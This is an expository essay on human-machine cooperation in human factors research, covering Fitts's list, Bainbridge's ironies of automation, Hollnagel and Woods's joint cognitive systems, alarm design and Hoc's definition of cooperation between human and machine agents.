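# Can a machine be a cooperative agent? Human-machine cooperation and joint cognitive systems

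## How automation raised the question

Human-machine cooperation and joint cognitive systems are two frameworks for studying how people and automatic machines work together in cockpits, control rooms, air traffic control centres and cars. Both come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and how to design it to suit them. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treat human and machine as a joint cognitive system, one unit that controls a process. The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc treats them as two cooperating agents, each with goals that can help or hinder the other's. The frameworks developed in the 1980s and 1990s. By then machines could fly aircraft and run plants for long stretches without step-by-step orders, and the usual method of dividing work between people and machines had run into problems.

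### Fitts's list

That method goes back to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control for the National Research Council. Fitts and his nine co-authors wanted a general way to decide which parts of the work the human does and which the machine does, a problem now called function allocation. They compared humans and machines in eleven statements, paraphrased here from the reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

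| Humans appeared better at | Machines of the day appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
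| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

On a literal reading the list is a rule for designers: automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

One problem with the list is that its entries become outdated as machines improve. Fitts and his co-authors acknowledged this, writing that they could not foresee what engineers would one day build. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that surpassed people at face recognition and lip-reading under certain circumstances. Updating the list would fix this problem, but it is not the only one.

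The assumption that each function has one best performer at all times is harder to repair. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge collected some results that conflict with it. Ephrath and Young found that control was better by hand when people had a single control loop to manage (one quantity to hold at its target), but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. The right allocation therefore depends on what else is happening, which a designer with a list cannot know in advance. Some researchers responded by trying to move tasks back and forth between person and computer during the work. In Chu and Rouse's scheme, the computer took over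 decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, but only once three were waiting if the autopilot was steering.

Sidney Dekker and Woods raised a further objection in 2002, arguing that using a computer's strength to replace a human weakness also creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who remain, often unexpected ones. They advised designers to stop asking who does what and to ask instead how automated systems could become "team players".

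De Winter and Dodou defend the list against these criticisms, arguing that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine performs it better. They also complain that theories about teamwork give engineers no way to decide whether to automate a given function. The complaint is fair, but they defend the list as a theory that explains allocations already made, and explicitly do not judge it as a guide for engineering decisions. Such a theory does not help an operator predict what the computer is about to do. In 1962, Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

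### Machines that act

By the 1970s computers had made possible another arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, in which a human and a machine work on the same task. The machine has sensors, motors and a computer, and can make its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes direct control.

In the late 1970s, a manipulator arm under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt without the operator ordering each turn. The operator first recorded a series of positions and commands. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance was above a threshold the operator had set, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm went back for another turn. Otherwise, it moved on to the next part of the job. The operator could stop the arm with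 a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

The amount the computer does on its own can vary greatly under such an arrangement. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1, the human does the whole job of deciding. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 10, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human. The scale is a large improvement on a two-column list because it includes the levels between "human" and "machine". However, it grades who makes the final decision about an action and doesn't cover how the human and computer keep track of each other while they work.

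They need to keep track because most of the settings at issue are dynamic situations, which change by themselves and which the operator only partly controls. The standard contrast is a text editor, where the document stays as it is until the writer presses a key. A refinery, a ship or a sector of airspace keeps changing whether or not anyone acts, so even waiting has consequences. In most such places, automatic machines are also acting on the process.

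A machine that acts on the process is a different sort of colleague, or tool, from one that only displays information. Suppose a tank has a slow leak. A gauge would show the level falling, and an operator who distrusted the gauge could ignore it without changing anything in the tank. An automatic controller would open the inlet valve a little further to keep the level on target. The operator would see nothing unusual until the valve was fully open and the controller could no longer compensate. Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, working against its symptoms until the trend is beyond control, and she concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. The operator in such a case has to understand both the process and what the machine is doing to it, and can easily mistake the effects of one for the other.

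### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate, she argued, because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. Yet designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that those who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers who try to remove the operator also leave that person an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not think how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

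Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. The studies she cites compare beginners with experts; she inferred the loss of expertise from the way physical skills decay, which is plausible. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator whom an alarm has just summoned has not had that time. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator needs to take over, so the task requires more skill than average from a person who has had less practice.

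Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge described a worse problem, which she said made the monitor's task impossible. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the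 operator should judge.

Her last irony is that the automated systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Some of these concerns were older than Bainbridge or her readers may have realised. De Winter and Dodou show that the 1951 report already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over from them, and that it predicted pilots would lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot. The problems also persisted after Bainbridge named them. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed three domains that depend heavily on technology and used case studies to look for ironies that remain.

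Bainbridge's proposals departed from the list. Under the heading "Human computer collaboration", she wrote that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. She added that the person must also know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in human teams whose responsibilities are unclear.

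### Agent, partner and responsible party

When people talk about collaborating with a machine, they easily treat three separate questions as one: whether it is an agent, whether it is a partner, and whether it can be responsible for what it does.

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that pursues goals and acts on its surroundings, whether or not it is conscious or can be blamed. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, use the word in about this way, for natural and artificial things that perceive the world and influence it towards situations they prefer. They imagine two people carrying a table, then replace one of them with a machine. A plain wagon that bears the weight assists with the load but controls nothing, whereas a robot that senses the room and steers the table away from obstacles shares control with the person at the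 other end. In this minimal sense an autopilot is an agent, and arguably so is a thermostat, so calling a machine an agent commits one to rather little.

Whether a machine can be a partner depends on how it works with someone else. An autopilot may hold an altitude better than any pilot yet give no warning that it is close to the limit of what it can correct. Flemisch and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to control part of a process from the ability to cooperate with others who also control it, since a machine can control well but cooperate poorly.

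A moral agent is a being that can properly be praised, blamed or held to account. Pursuing goals and working well with others is not enough to be one. A guide dog does both, and can refuse to lead its owner into traffic, but people do not hold it to account for its mistakes.

The engineering literature has often blurred this last distinction by using "responsibility" to mean a share of the work. Fitts and his co-authors described their problem as "dividing responsibility between men and machines", but they were dividing tasks. Authority is the power to decide or carry out an action, and Flemisch and colleagues argue that an agent needs it before it can control anything. Responsibility is having to answer for an action and its results. A car's emergency braking system has the authority to apply the brakes, but it does not have to answer for applying them on an empty motorway. Bainbridge's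 human monitor is in the reverse position, responsible for decisions that a computer makes and that no human can check in time. She considered this one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible".

Hollnagel and Woods came to these problems through industrial control, particularly nuclear power. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, names three sources of their approach: the growing complexity of computerised work, new technology that organisations deployed badly (he cites the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident), and models that treated people as simple processors of information. Hoc had a similar starting point. He observed that most research on people and computers dealt with static situations, in which the user fully controls the machine, and he wanted a framework for aircraft and air traffic control, where no one has full control.

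The two sides are colleagues and share much of their vocabulary. According to Flemisch and colleagues, Hollnagel and Woods were among the first to suggest the word "cooperation" for humans and machines, in 1983. Hoc, Hollnagel and Pietro Carlo Cacciabue edited *Expertise and technology* (1995), whose stated challenge was to design "an actual cooperation between human experts and computers". Its subtitle includes Hoc's theme, "human-computer cooperation", and its opening chapter, *Work with Technology*, begins from Hollnagel's, the "joint system" of people and machines that a given task needs. The same passage defines the operator as the person in charge of controlling the system and responsible for its performance.

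## Joint cognitive systems: human and machine as one unit

Hollnagel and Woods call their approach cognitive systems engineering. They changed the meaning of its central term, "cognitive system", between their 1983 paper and their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. In 1983, a machine had to do something like thinking to count as part of a joint system. By 2005, even a hand tool counted, so the framework could describe people and machines together without settling whether the machine was an agent.

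### What counts as a cognitive system

Hollnagel and Woods (1983), in *Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles*, defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. They added that a machine has an "image" of its operator, much as operators have a mental model of their machine. A machine does not have to think to have such an image, because its design can contain assumptions about the operator. For example, a control panel that lists forty alarms in the order they arrived contains its designer's assumption that a reader can sort them in the time available. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to make the machine's image match real users.

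Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), kept most of this definition. A cognitive system pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify what it does. It is also "both data- and concept-driven", roughly meaning that it reacts to what it observes and also looks for what it expects. People fit this definition, but Woods applied a looser test to machines, counting anything that performs tasks normally associated with human cognition as an artificial cognitive system. The expert systems of the time, programs that diagnosed diseases or equipment faults, met this test even though they had very little knowledge of themselves. Woods then described a third type, the joint cognitive system, which is a single integrated system consisting of a human and an artificial cognitive system.

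Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of the book, quotes the 2005 definition of a cognitive system as one that can change its behavior in light of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". The definition does not mention knowledge. Entropy is a measure of disorder in physics, and it tends to grow when nobody intervenes. An anti-entropic end is a state of order that would decay if the system stopped working to maintain it, such as the warmth of a heated house or the course of a ship. Baxter puts the definition more simply, saying that a cognitive system can control what it does. Most living organisms and some machines qualify.

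The book is not entirely consistent about what a system must do to qualify as a cognitive system. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) quotes a later passage that defines one as "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior", with no mention of experience. A thermostat meets this second definition because it keeps a room warm against a constant loss of heat. It meets the first if reading a temperature counts as experience, but not if experience implies learning. The framework still works despite this vagueness because the machine no longer has to be a cognitive system. Sanderson explains that, in the 2005 account, a joint cognitive system is one cognitive system plus at least one other thing it uses in its work, which can be a second cognitive system, a physical object or a set of rules. This definition includes a nurse with a paper chart, which would not have counted as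 a joint cognitive system in 1985.

This definition covers nearly all human activity. According to Baxter, a person alone is not a joint cognitive system, but two people are, and so is a person with any artefact. In practice, researchers limit the term to cases with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the artefact involves a process that moves at its own pace. The third feature covers the dynamic situations found in control rooms and cockpits.

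### Co-agency

In Hollnagel and Woods's account, co-agency rather than interaction holds such a system together. A researcher studying co-agency asks whether the pilot and autopilot together keep the aircraft on its approach. Someone studying interaction treats them as two things with an interface between them and might ask how quickly the pilot reads the display of the autopilot's mode. Reading the display quickly is only useful if it helps keep the aircraft on its approach.

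Bade reports Hollnagel and Woods's view that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that it is practical to describe them as if they did. They added that the purpose of the joint system is often the purpose of its human part. This lets an analyst avoid the question of whether an autopilot really has a purpose. But if the unit has one purpose, and that purpose is the operator's, it becomes awkward to describe a machine that is working towards something else. The automatic controller that keeps a leaking tank full is holding the level, as its designer set it to do, but the operator wants to know about the leak. A joint description can record that the pair has failed to control the tank, but to explain the failure the analyst has to separate the controller's target from the operator's goal again.

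A diagram that Woods has used since the 1980s leaves the machine's status similarly open. As Sanderson describes it, the diagram links agents, artefacts and the external world, and Woods holds that studying the three separately and combining the results is not enough to understand cognitive work. He counts technology as an artefact but cognitive systems as agents, so an autopilot could be either.

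Researchers should therefore observe qualified people doing realistic work with tools like those they normally use, because removing any of these three conditions changes the work. Even a well-controlled test of students clicking on an unfamiliar screen would not meet this standard.

### Where the system ends

If any combination of people and objects can be a joint system, an analyst has to decide where to draw its boundary. Baxter says that the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis determine this. If the aim is to control a car's speed and position, the system is the driver and the car, and other traffic belongs to the environment. If the aim is to control the flow of traffic on a motorway, the system has to include all the drivers and their cars, along with the speed limits, the signs and the control centre that sets them. A traffic jam, which disturbs the first system from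 outside, is part of the second system's own behaviour.

Whether a machine improves control can depend on the choice of system boundary. An automatic brake that stops a car hard whenever the gap ahead closes may prevent a collision for that driver but start a jam a kilometre behind. It would then improve control in the system of driver and car but reduce it in the wider traffic system. Neither boundary is the true one, so a claim that a device "improves control" is incomplete without a stated boundary.

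In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (2003), Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau applied the narrower boundary in a project at Saab Automobile. They treated driver and car as one "joint driver-vehicle system" because modern cars have automatic functions that sometimes take over and sometimes run alongside the driver's actions. They defined the system as in control if no unexpected conditions arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. By this definition, a car that skids on ice and recovers is in control, whether the driver or the stability system corrected the skid.

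They described driving as four control loops that run at the same time:

- Tracking keeps the car's speed and lane position where they should be. Skilled drivers do it with little attention, and each correction takes less than a second.
- Regulating sets the values that tracking works to, such as a target speed or a place in the next lane during an overtaking manoeuvre.
- Monitoring follows the state of the car and the traffic around it, and produces the plans that the faster loops carry out.
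- Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the trip, mostly before it starts.

Hollnagel and colleagues argued that drivers obviously hold their lane, overtake and worry about fuel all at once, whereas earlier models had assumed that control operates at one level at a time and switches between levels. Their model also shows how a change at one level affects the others. A new arrival time at the targeting level may lead to riskier overtaking at a lower level. A safety system that brakes suddenly disturbs tracking, which forces the driver to rethink the manoeuvre and, if the disturbance is large enough, the plan as well. An engineer can therefore assess a new function first at its intended level and then look for side effects at the others. In 2003, Hollnagel and colleagues rated automation as high for tracking, medium for regulating and low for monitoring and targeting.

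Even in this paper, Hollnagel and colleagues return to describing human and machine as two parties. While explaining why the driver and the car need a joint model, they write that a driver must now "co-operate—and sometimes compete—with several automated systems", although competition requires at least two parties.

### Four modes of control

The loops describe what a joint system controls, and Hollnagel's 1993 contextual control model describes how well the system controls it. Hollnagel objected to models in which an operator works through a fixed sequence of mental steps. He argued that operators choose their next action according to the context and their competence, which consists of the actions possible at that moment and the plans, rules and habits available to guide them. Control falls into one of four modes, depending on how far ahead the operator can plan. The driving examples are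 only illustrations.

| Control mode | How the operator chooses the next action | A driver looking for an exit on an unfamiliar motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | By long-term goals, with an eye to what each action requires and leads to | Studies the route beforehand and changes lane in good time |
| Tactical | By known rules and procedures, over a short horizon | Moves over at the first sign for the exit |
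| Opportunistic | By whatever stands out, or by habit | Follows the most conspicuous sign or the car in front |
| Scrambled | Without a plan, in haste or panic | Brakes and swerves when the exit appears |

The main influence on the mode is the time operators think they have. An operator in scrambled control who does the wrong thing ends up further from the goal with even less time, so the panic deepens. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the operator feels less rushed and returns to a higher mode of control. If this is right, machines are valuable partly because they give people time. An autopilot that holds an aircraft steady while the crew work out what has failed helps them stay in tactical control, while one that disconnects without warning can push them straight into a lower mode.

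Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, ran what they call the first independent test of the model. They asked 24 teams of four people to balance a simulated gas network in which each member ran one area. Demand for gas changed without notice, and changes to the overall supply were expensive, so the teams did best if they coordinated. Half the teams sat together and half worked from separate locations by telephone and video. Half saw a picture of valves, pipes and gas holders, while the other half saw a hexagon that summarised six measures of the network and became irregular as the network moved away from the ideal state.

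A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. Hollnagel had predicted that people would move through the modes in order, and only five of the 280 changes of mode skipped one. Three of those five went directly from tactical to scrambled control. Stanton and colleagues had noted beforehand that the model does not entirely rule out this jump.

This is good evidence that the modes form an ordered scale, but weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of time. The modes differ mainly in how much planning they involve, so a team whose planning deteriorates gradually will pass through neighbouring modes whatever the cause. Stanton and colleagues did not measure how much time the teams felt they had. Their other result is more useful for the joint view. Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control with either display, while teams that worked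 apart with the pictorial display spent more time in scrambled control. The groups did not differ in experience, so the degree of control seems to have depended on how the experimenters arranged people and equipment, as one would expect if control belongs to the whole system. The test was modest, though, with six teams in each arrangement, one hour of practice, and students making up three quarters of the participants.

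### Artefacts that amplify and artefacts that interpret

A display like the hexagon takes over some of the operator's mental work. Hollnagel and Woods, drawing on the philosopher Don Ihde, distinguished two relations between a user and an artefact. In an embodiment relation, the artefact extends the user's body and amplifies what the user can already do. In a hermeneutic relation, the artefact interprets the world for the user and handles all communication between the two. Binoculars are a simple example of the first, since the user still looks at the ship, while a screen that reads "no vessels nearby" is an example of the second.

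They preferred amplification, and Bade quotes them as making it the purpose of their whole discipline. Their argument comes from cybernetics, the theory of control, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it faces. An amplifying artefact adds its own variety to the operator's, so the pair can handle a wider range of disturbances than the operator could alone. With an interpreting artefact, the operator's understanding may come to depend on the surface of the display, a condition they call "representation-dependent shallow knowledge". They thought people would be more likely to use a computer as an interpreter as it became more sophisticated.

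The two kinds of artefact also tend to fail differently. An operator can see that binoculars are dirty, but a screen that wrongly shows no vessels looks the same as one that correctly shows none, and an operator with only the screen has nothing to check it against.

Hollnagel and Woods extended the criticism to simple interfaces. A menu with a few choices is easy to use as long as the designer has foreseen the situation, but it forces people to act like automata and makes it hard to explore how the system works. They doubted that interfaces that adapt to their users would solve these problems in general.

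The preference for amplification goes too far as a design rule. Nobody can sense the conditions inside a reactor core, or see an aircraft at night two hundred kilometres away. Some instrument must interpret them, and if its interpretation is better than the operator's, it would be odd to do without it. The distinction is useful for asking what the operator can still check. An operator can check more when a display shows the readings behind a warning than when it shows only the warning.

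### Woods's computer consultant

The 1985 article applies the joint view to a particular machine in the most detail. Woods imagined a computer consultant of the kind expert-system developers were trying to build, and left readers to judge how closely it resembled real products. The user starts a session and supplies the data the machine prompts for, and the machine proposes a solution. The user may request an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer, and then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers consider the machine a success if its solutions are usually correct.

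In Woods's account, this leaves the human to gather the machine's data and carry out its decisions, since the machine cannot examine a patient or turn a valve. The person is also supposed to filter out bad solutions before acting on them. Woods argued that designers who talk about the interface between user and machine have in fact turned the user into an interface between the machine and the world. When users reject the machine's advice, the designers see a problem of "user acceptance" and look for ways to make the system more attractive. Woods quoted one proposal to let physicians enter facts they consider important even if the program does not use them. He thought users' resistance was very often a symptom of a bad connection between the person and the machine, for instance one in which the machine controls the conversation.

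The filtering job is also harder than it looks. Such programs often list possible diagnoses with a confidence figure for each, and the user has to decide whether to act on the most likely one or on a less likely one that would be fatal if missed. The figures can also mislead. Woods points out that the methods behind them often support only a ranking, while the display presents them as quantities. A user who sees 0.8 and 0.4 may conclude that the first diagnosis is twice as likely, when the program has established only that it ranks higher.

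There was also little reason to think that people could tell good machine solutions from bad ones, and Woods wrote that researchers knew very little about what affects this ability. A careful user could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then both are doing the same job, and the machine hasn't helped with the parts the person finds difficult. The only other practical option is to accept or reject the whole solution, which puts users who must answer for the outcome in what Woods calls a responsibility-authority double bind. In an account he quotes, an experienced chip designer had to choose between letting a program lay out all the wiring and doing it all himself. If the program stopped with five wires left to connect, he was supposed to finish the job, but he didn't know why it had placed anything where it had, so he had to start the whole problem again. Woods and Hollnagel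 later turned this point into a law, that it is not cooperation if one party does everything.

Woods proposed instead judging the human and the machine as one system, whose performance "should be greater than the possible performance of either element alone". He expected the hypothetical consultant to fail this test, with the pair doing no better than the machine alone and perhaps worse.

Woods based his view of what would work better on Alty and Coombs's research into how university computer users got help from human advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good machine adviser should help with the user's own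 plan by warning of side effects, pointing out missing preconditions and answering what-if questions. The person stays in charge, and the machine "functions more as a staff member". This comparison is surprising from a founder of the one-unit view, since staff members are separate agents who cooperate. Woods also extended the findings from human advisers to machines by analogy, and the article reports no trial in which a machine of the better kind outperformed one of the worse kind.

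The criterion is less useful when a machine is close to perfect at a task, because no pair can do much better and insisting on a human contribution would only add errors. Woods allowed for something like this when he accepted that a fully automated decision system could be right for dangerous work. Where a human remains, however, under the criterion a buyer should test the pair, because testing the machine alone can lead to the opposite conclusion.

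### Two alarms

The simplest joint system of this sort is an alarm and the person who responds to it. Woods and Robert Sorkin modelled it as two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor decides whether something is wrong, then a person uses the alarm and any other evidence to decide whether to act. They found that the pair could do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending largely on how readily the alarm sounded and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy.

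A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of cases contain a fault. Alarm A catches 95% of faults and gives a false warning in 5% of normal cases. Alarm B catches 80% of faults and gives a false warning in 1% of normal cases. Suppose also that operators respond to each alarm's warnings at random, at a rate equal to the share that are real. If a quarter of the warnings are real, they respond to a quarter of them. Of 10,000 cases, 100 have a fault and 9,900 do not.

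| Per 10,000 cases | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95 / 590, about 16% | 80 / 179, about 45% |
| Faults the operators act on | about 15 | about 36 |
| False alarms the operators act on | about 80 | about 44 |

A person and alarm together catch more than twice as many faults with B as with A, and waste less effort on false alarms, but an engineer who tested the alarms for the share of faults they catch would choose A. Overall accuracy happens to favour B here, but it is no better as a guide, because an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99% of cases.

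This result depends on the assumed response rule. If operators acted on every alarm, A would catch 95 faults and B only 80. A catches more faults as long as operators respond to its alarms more than about 84% as often as they respond to B's (80 divided by 95). Acting on every alarm makes sense if missing a fault is more than about five times as bad as responding needlessly for A, or about 1.2 times as bad for B. In a nuclear plant, a missed fault could easily be far worse than that, so ignoring A's alarms would be a mistake. Tired operators may still ignore them after answering thirty false alarms since midnight.

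The two alarms are almost equally good at telling faults from normal running. Signal detection theory, which Sorkin and Woods used, separates a detector's sensitivity from its threshold for responding. On the theory's standard measure of sensitivity, d′, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of readings, A scores about 3.3 and B about 3.2. The main difference is that A sounds on weaker evidence. If its designer raised the threshold until it gave false alarms in only 1% of normal cases, A would catch about 83% of faults. Under the same response rule, the pair would then catch about 38%, up from 15%, with no improvement in the sensor. Woods reports the same pattern from the models, in which the evidence from even a sensitive alarm quickly loses value if the alarm is biased for or against sounding.

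The example supports Hollnagel and Woods on what to measure. It also shows that explaining the measurement requires treating the alarm and the operator as separate decision makers, each with its own threshold, and asking how the behaviour of one changes that of the other.

### A test with nurses

Forty years later, Woods was still asking whether people can filter a machine's output. He, Dane Morey and Michael Rayo describe an experiment on this question in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants had either no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI notes marking the relevant vital signs, or both the prediction and the notes.

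When the predictions were most accurate, the participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did unaided. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% loss means that the ratings no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger loss means that they tended to reverse them. Adding notes to a prediction made no significant difference, and notes alone had a weaker effect in the same directions.

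Nurses working without AI easily handled cases on which the algorithm did badly, but misleading predictions led them to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly. The nurses and the algorithm looked like a good match when considered separately, but they did not meet Woods's criterion, under which a good pair would have kept the nurses' strength on those cases. The follow-up analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, which is the ability that Woods had doubted in 1985.

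Almost all the participants were students, and the three authors have an interest in the result because they are developing software for this type of joint test. Their method deliberately includes cases where the AI does badly. It can show how much a wrong prediction misleads people, but not whether a hospital would do better or worse over a year, which depends on how often the predictions are misleading on real wards.

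## Human-machine cooperation: Hoc's definition and its parts

An alarm and its operator proved easier to understand as two decision makers, each changing what the other does. Hoc's framework begins with pairs of this kind. Hoc (1996), in *Supervision et contrôle de processus*, a book on how people control changing processes, set out two minimal conditions for cooperation, which Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, quote in English:

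- Each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other over goals, resources, procedures and the like (the interference condition).
- Each agent tries to manage the interference so as to facilitate the individual activities, the common task if there is one, or both (the management condition).

Hoc and the engineer Patrick Millot reworded the definition in 1997 in *Human-Machine Cooperation: Metaphor or possible reality?* *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, by Millot and Vanderhaegen, quotes the new version, which requires each agent to try to detect and process interference "to make the other's activities easier". This wording excludes rivals, who also manage interference but for their own benefit.

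### What the conditions require of a machine

The interference condition is easy to meet. Guiost and colleagues explain that the goals in question belong to particular tasks and are not the overall aims of controlling the process. An autopilot therefore needs a target altitude and a way of returning to it, but it does not need the goal of keeping the flight safe. The autopilot and the pilot must also be able to affect each other's work. A program that forecasts the weather does not meet the condition, because it changes pilots' plans but nothing the pilots do changes the forecast. In *On cooperation in multi-agent systems*, a report of a debate among AI researchers, Doran, Franklin and colleagues (1997) give the example of two programs, one that filters email and one that gathers information from the web, which do not cooperate because their tasks are unrelated.

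Unlike some other definitions in computer science, Hoc's does not require the agents to have a common task. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025), a survey of work with language-processing programs, defines cooperation as a human and a model pursuing a shared goal. In its formal version, the two choose actions to maximise a single measure of success, such as the share of tasks they complete. Hoc's definition also covers a delivery robot and a pedestrian who meet on a narrow pavement and each move aside. One could fit this case to the survey's definition by adding their progress together and calling the total a shared goal, but neither of them is pursuing that total.

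The management condition is harder to meet, because the machine has to respond to interference while it is working. A fixed guard on a power press keeps hands away from the tool, but only the designer managed any interference, before the press was in use. A light curtain detects interference between the press and the person when a hand breaks one of its beams, and stops the press to protect the person.

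Hoc added that the symmetry of his definition "can be only partly satisfied". This qualification is sensible, since a pilot can tell an autopilot about a change of plan only through the controls its designers provided. But it sets no minimum for the machine's contribution. If the person does all the adjusting, the machine is not a partner. A reasonable minimum is that the machine manages at least some of the interference.

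### Four kinds of interference

In his 2001 paper *Towards a cognitive approach to human-machine cooperation in dynamic situations*, Hoc distinguished several kinds of interference. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, had also started from interference between agents acting in a common world and built his account of coordination and cooperation from it. The examples below are invented. In air traffic control, a "conflict" means two or more aircraft are on course to come too close.

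| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | One agent needs the other's result before it can act | A program cannot calculate a turn until the controller has chosen which aircraft to turn |
| Interaction between goals | Each agent's way of reaching its goal affects the other's | The controller clears one aircraft to climb through a level to which the program is sending another |
| Redundancy | Both agents can do the same task | The program takes a simple conflict between two aircraft when the controller is busy |
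| Mutual control | Each agent checks the other's work | The program warns that the controller's turn is too small, and the controller rejects a route from the program that leads into a storm |

Interference in this sense can be positive or negative. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, which applies the 2001 framework to cars, counts mutual control as positive and conflict between driver and machine as negative. The same behaviour can be either. Hoc, Mars and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Machine Cooperation in Car Driving for Lateral Safety*, tested a device that alerted the driver when the car was more than 60 cm from the centre of its lane. The device either made a noise on the side to which the car had strayed or moved the steering wheel to prompt a correction. Such a warning could save a drowsy driver, but it is a nuisance to one who has moved over to pass a cyclist. The checking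 is also unequal, because the device monitors the driver's steering continuously, while the driver checks the device only by deciding whether to believe it.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses a better-known classification of interdependence, Malone and Crowston's 1990 theory of coordination, which does not include this kind of checking. The theory covers activities that need another activity's output, share a resource or must happen at related times. The first is Hoc's precondition, and he also recognised interference over resources. Redundancy and mutual control are missing because Malone and Crowston classified relations between activities, which might all belong to one person. Someone cooking alone has to coordinate the oven and the hob, but has no colleague to take over the sauce (redundancy) or notice that it is burning (mutual control).

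### Three levels of cooperation

Hoc also sorted cooperative activities into three levels by how far they are from immediate action, which Rauffet (2022) summarises in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The levels are easiest to see in Guiost and colleagues' example of two human controllers managing a sector of airspace. The planning controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for conflicts ahead, and the executive controller resolves them by changing the aircraft's paths.

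Cooperation in action deals with interference in the short term, as it happens or just before. For example, the planning controller might point out that a turn the executive controller is about to order will create a new conflict. Rauffet's summary includes creating interference, such as by disagreeing, among the activities at this level, so the objection is part of cooperating even though it interrupts the executive controller's work.

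Cooperation in planning produces and maintains a common frame of reference, the agents' shared picture of the situation and the team's plans. Suppose the controllers agree that northbound traffic will go below a storm and that the planning controller will inform the next sector. The executive controller can then order several descents without explaining each one. People usually build this picture by talking. Guiost and colleagues note that people also guess what a teammate has in mind so that they can talk less, and that these guesses are sometimes partly wrong.

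The third level, which Hoc called meta-cooperation, consists of a common code of communication and the partners' models of themselves and each other. These develop over a longer period of working together. After some months, the planning controller may know that a colleague prefers small, early turns, and both may know what "the usual" means. This knowledge makes planning quicker, which leaves less interference to resolve while acting.

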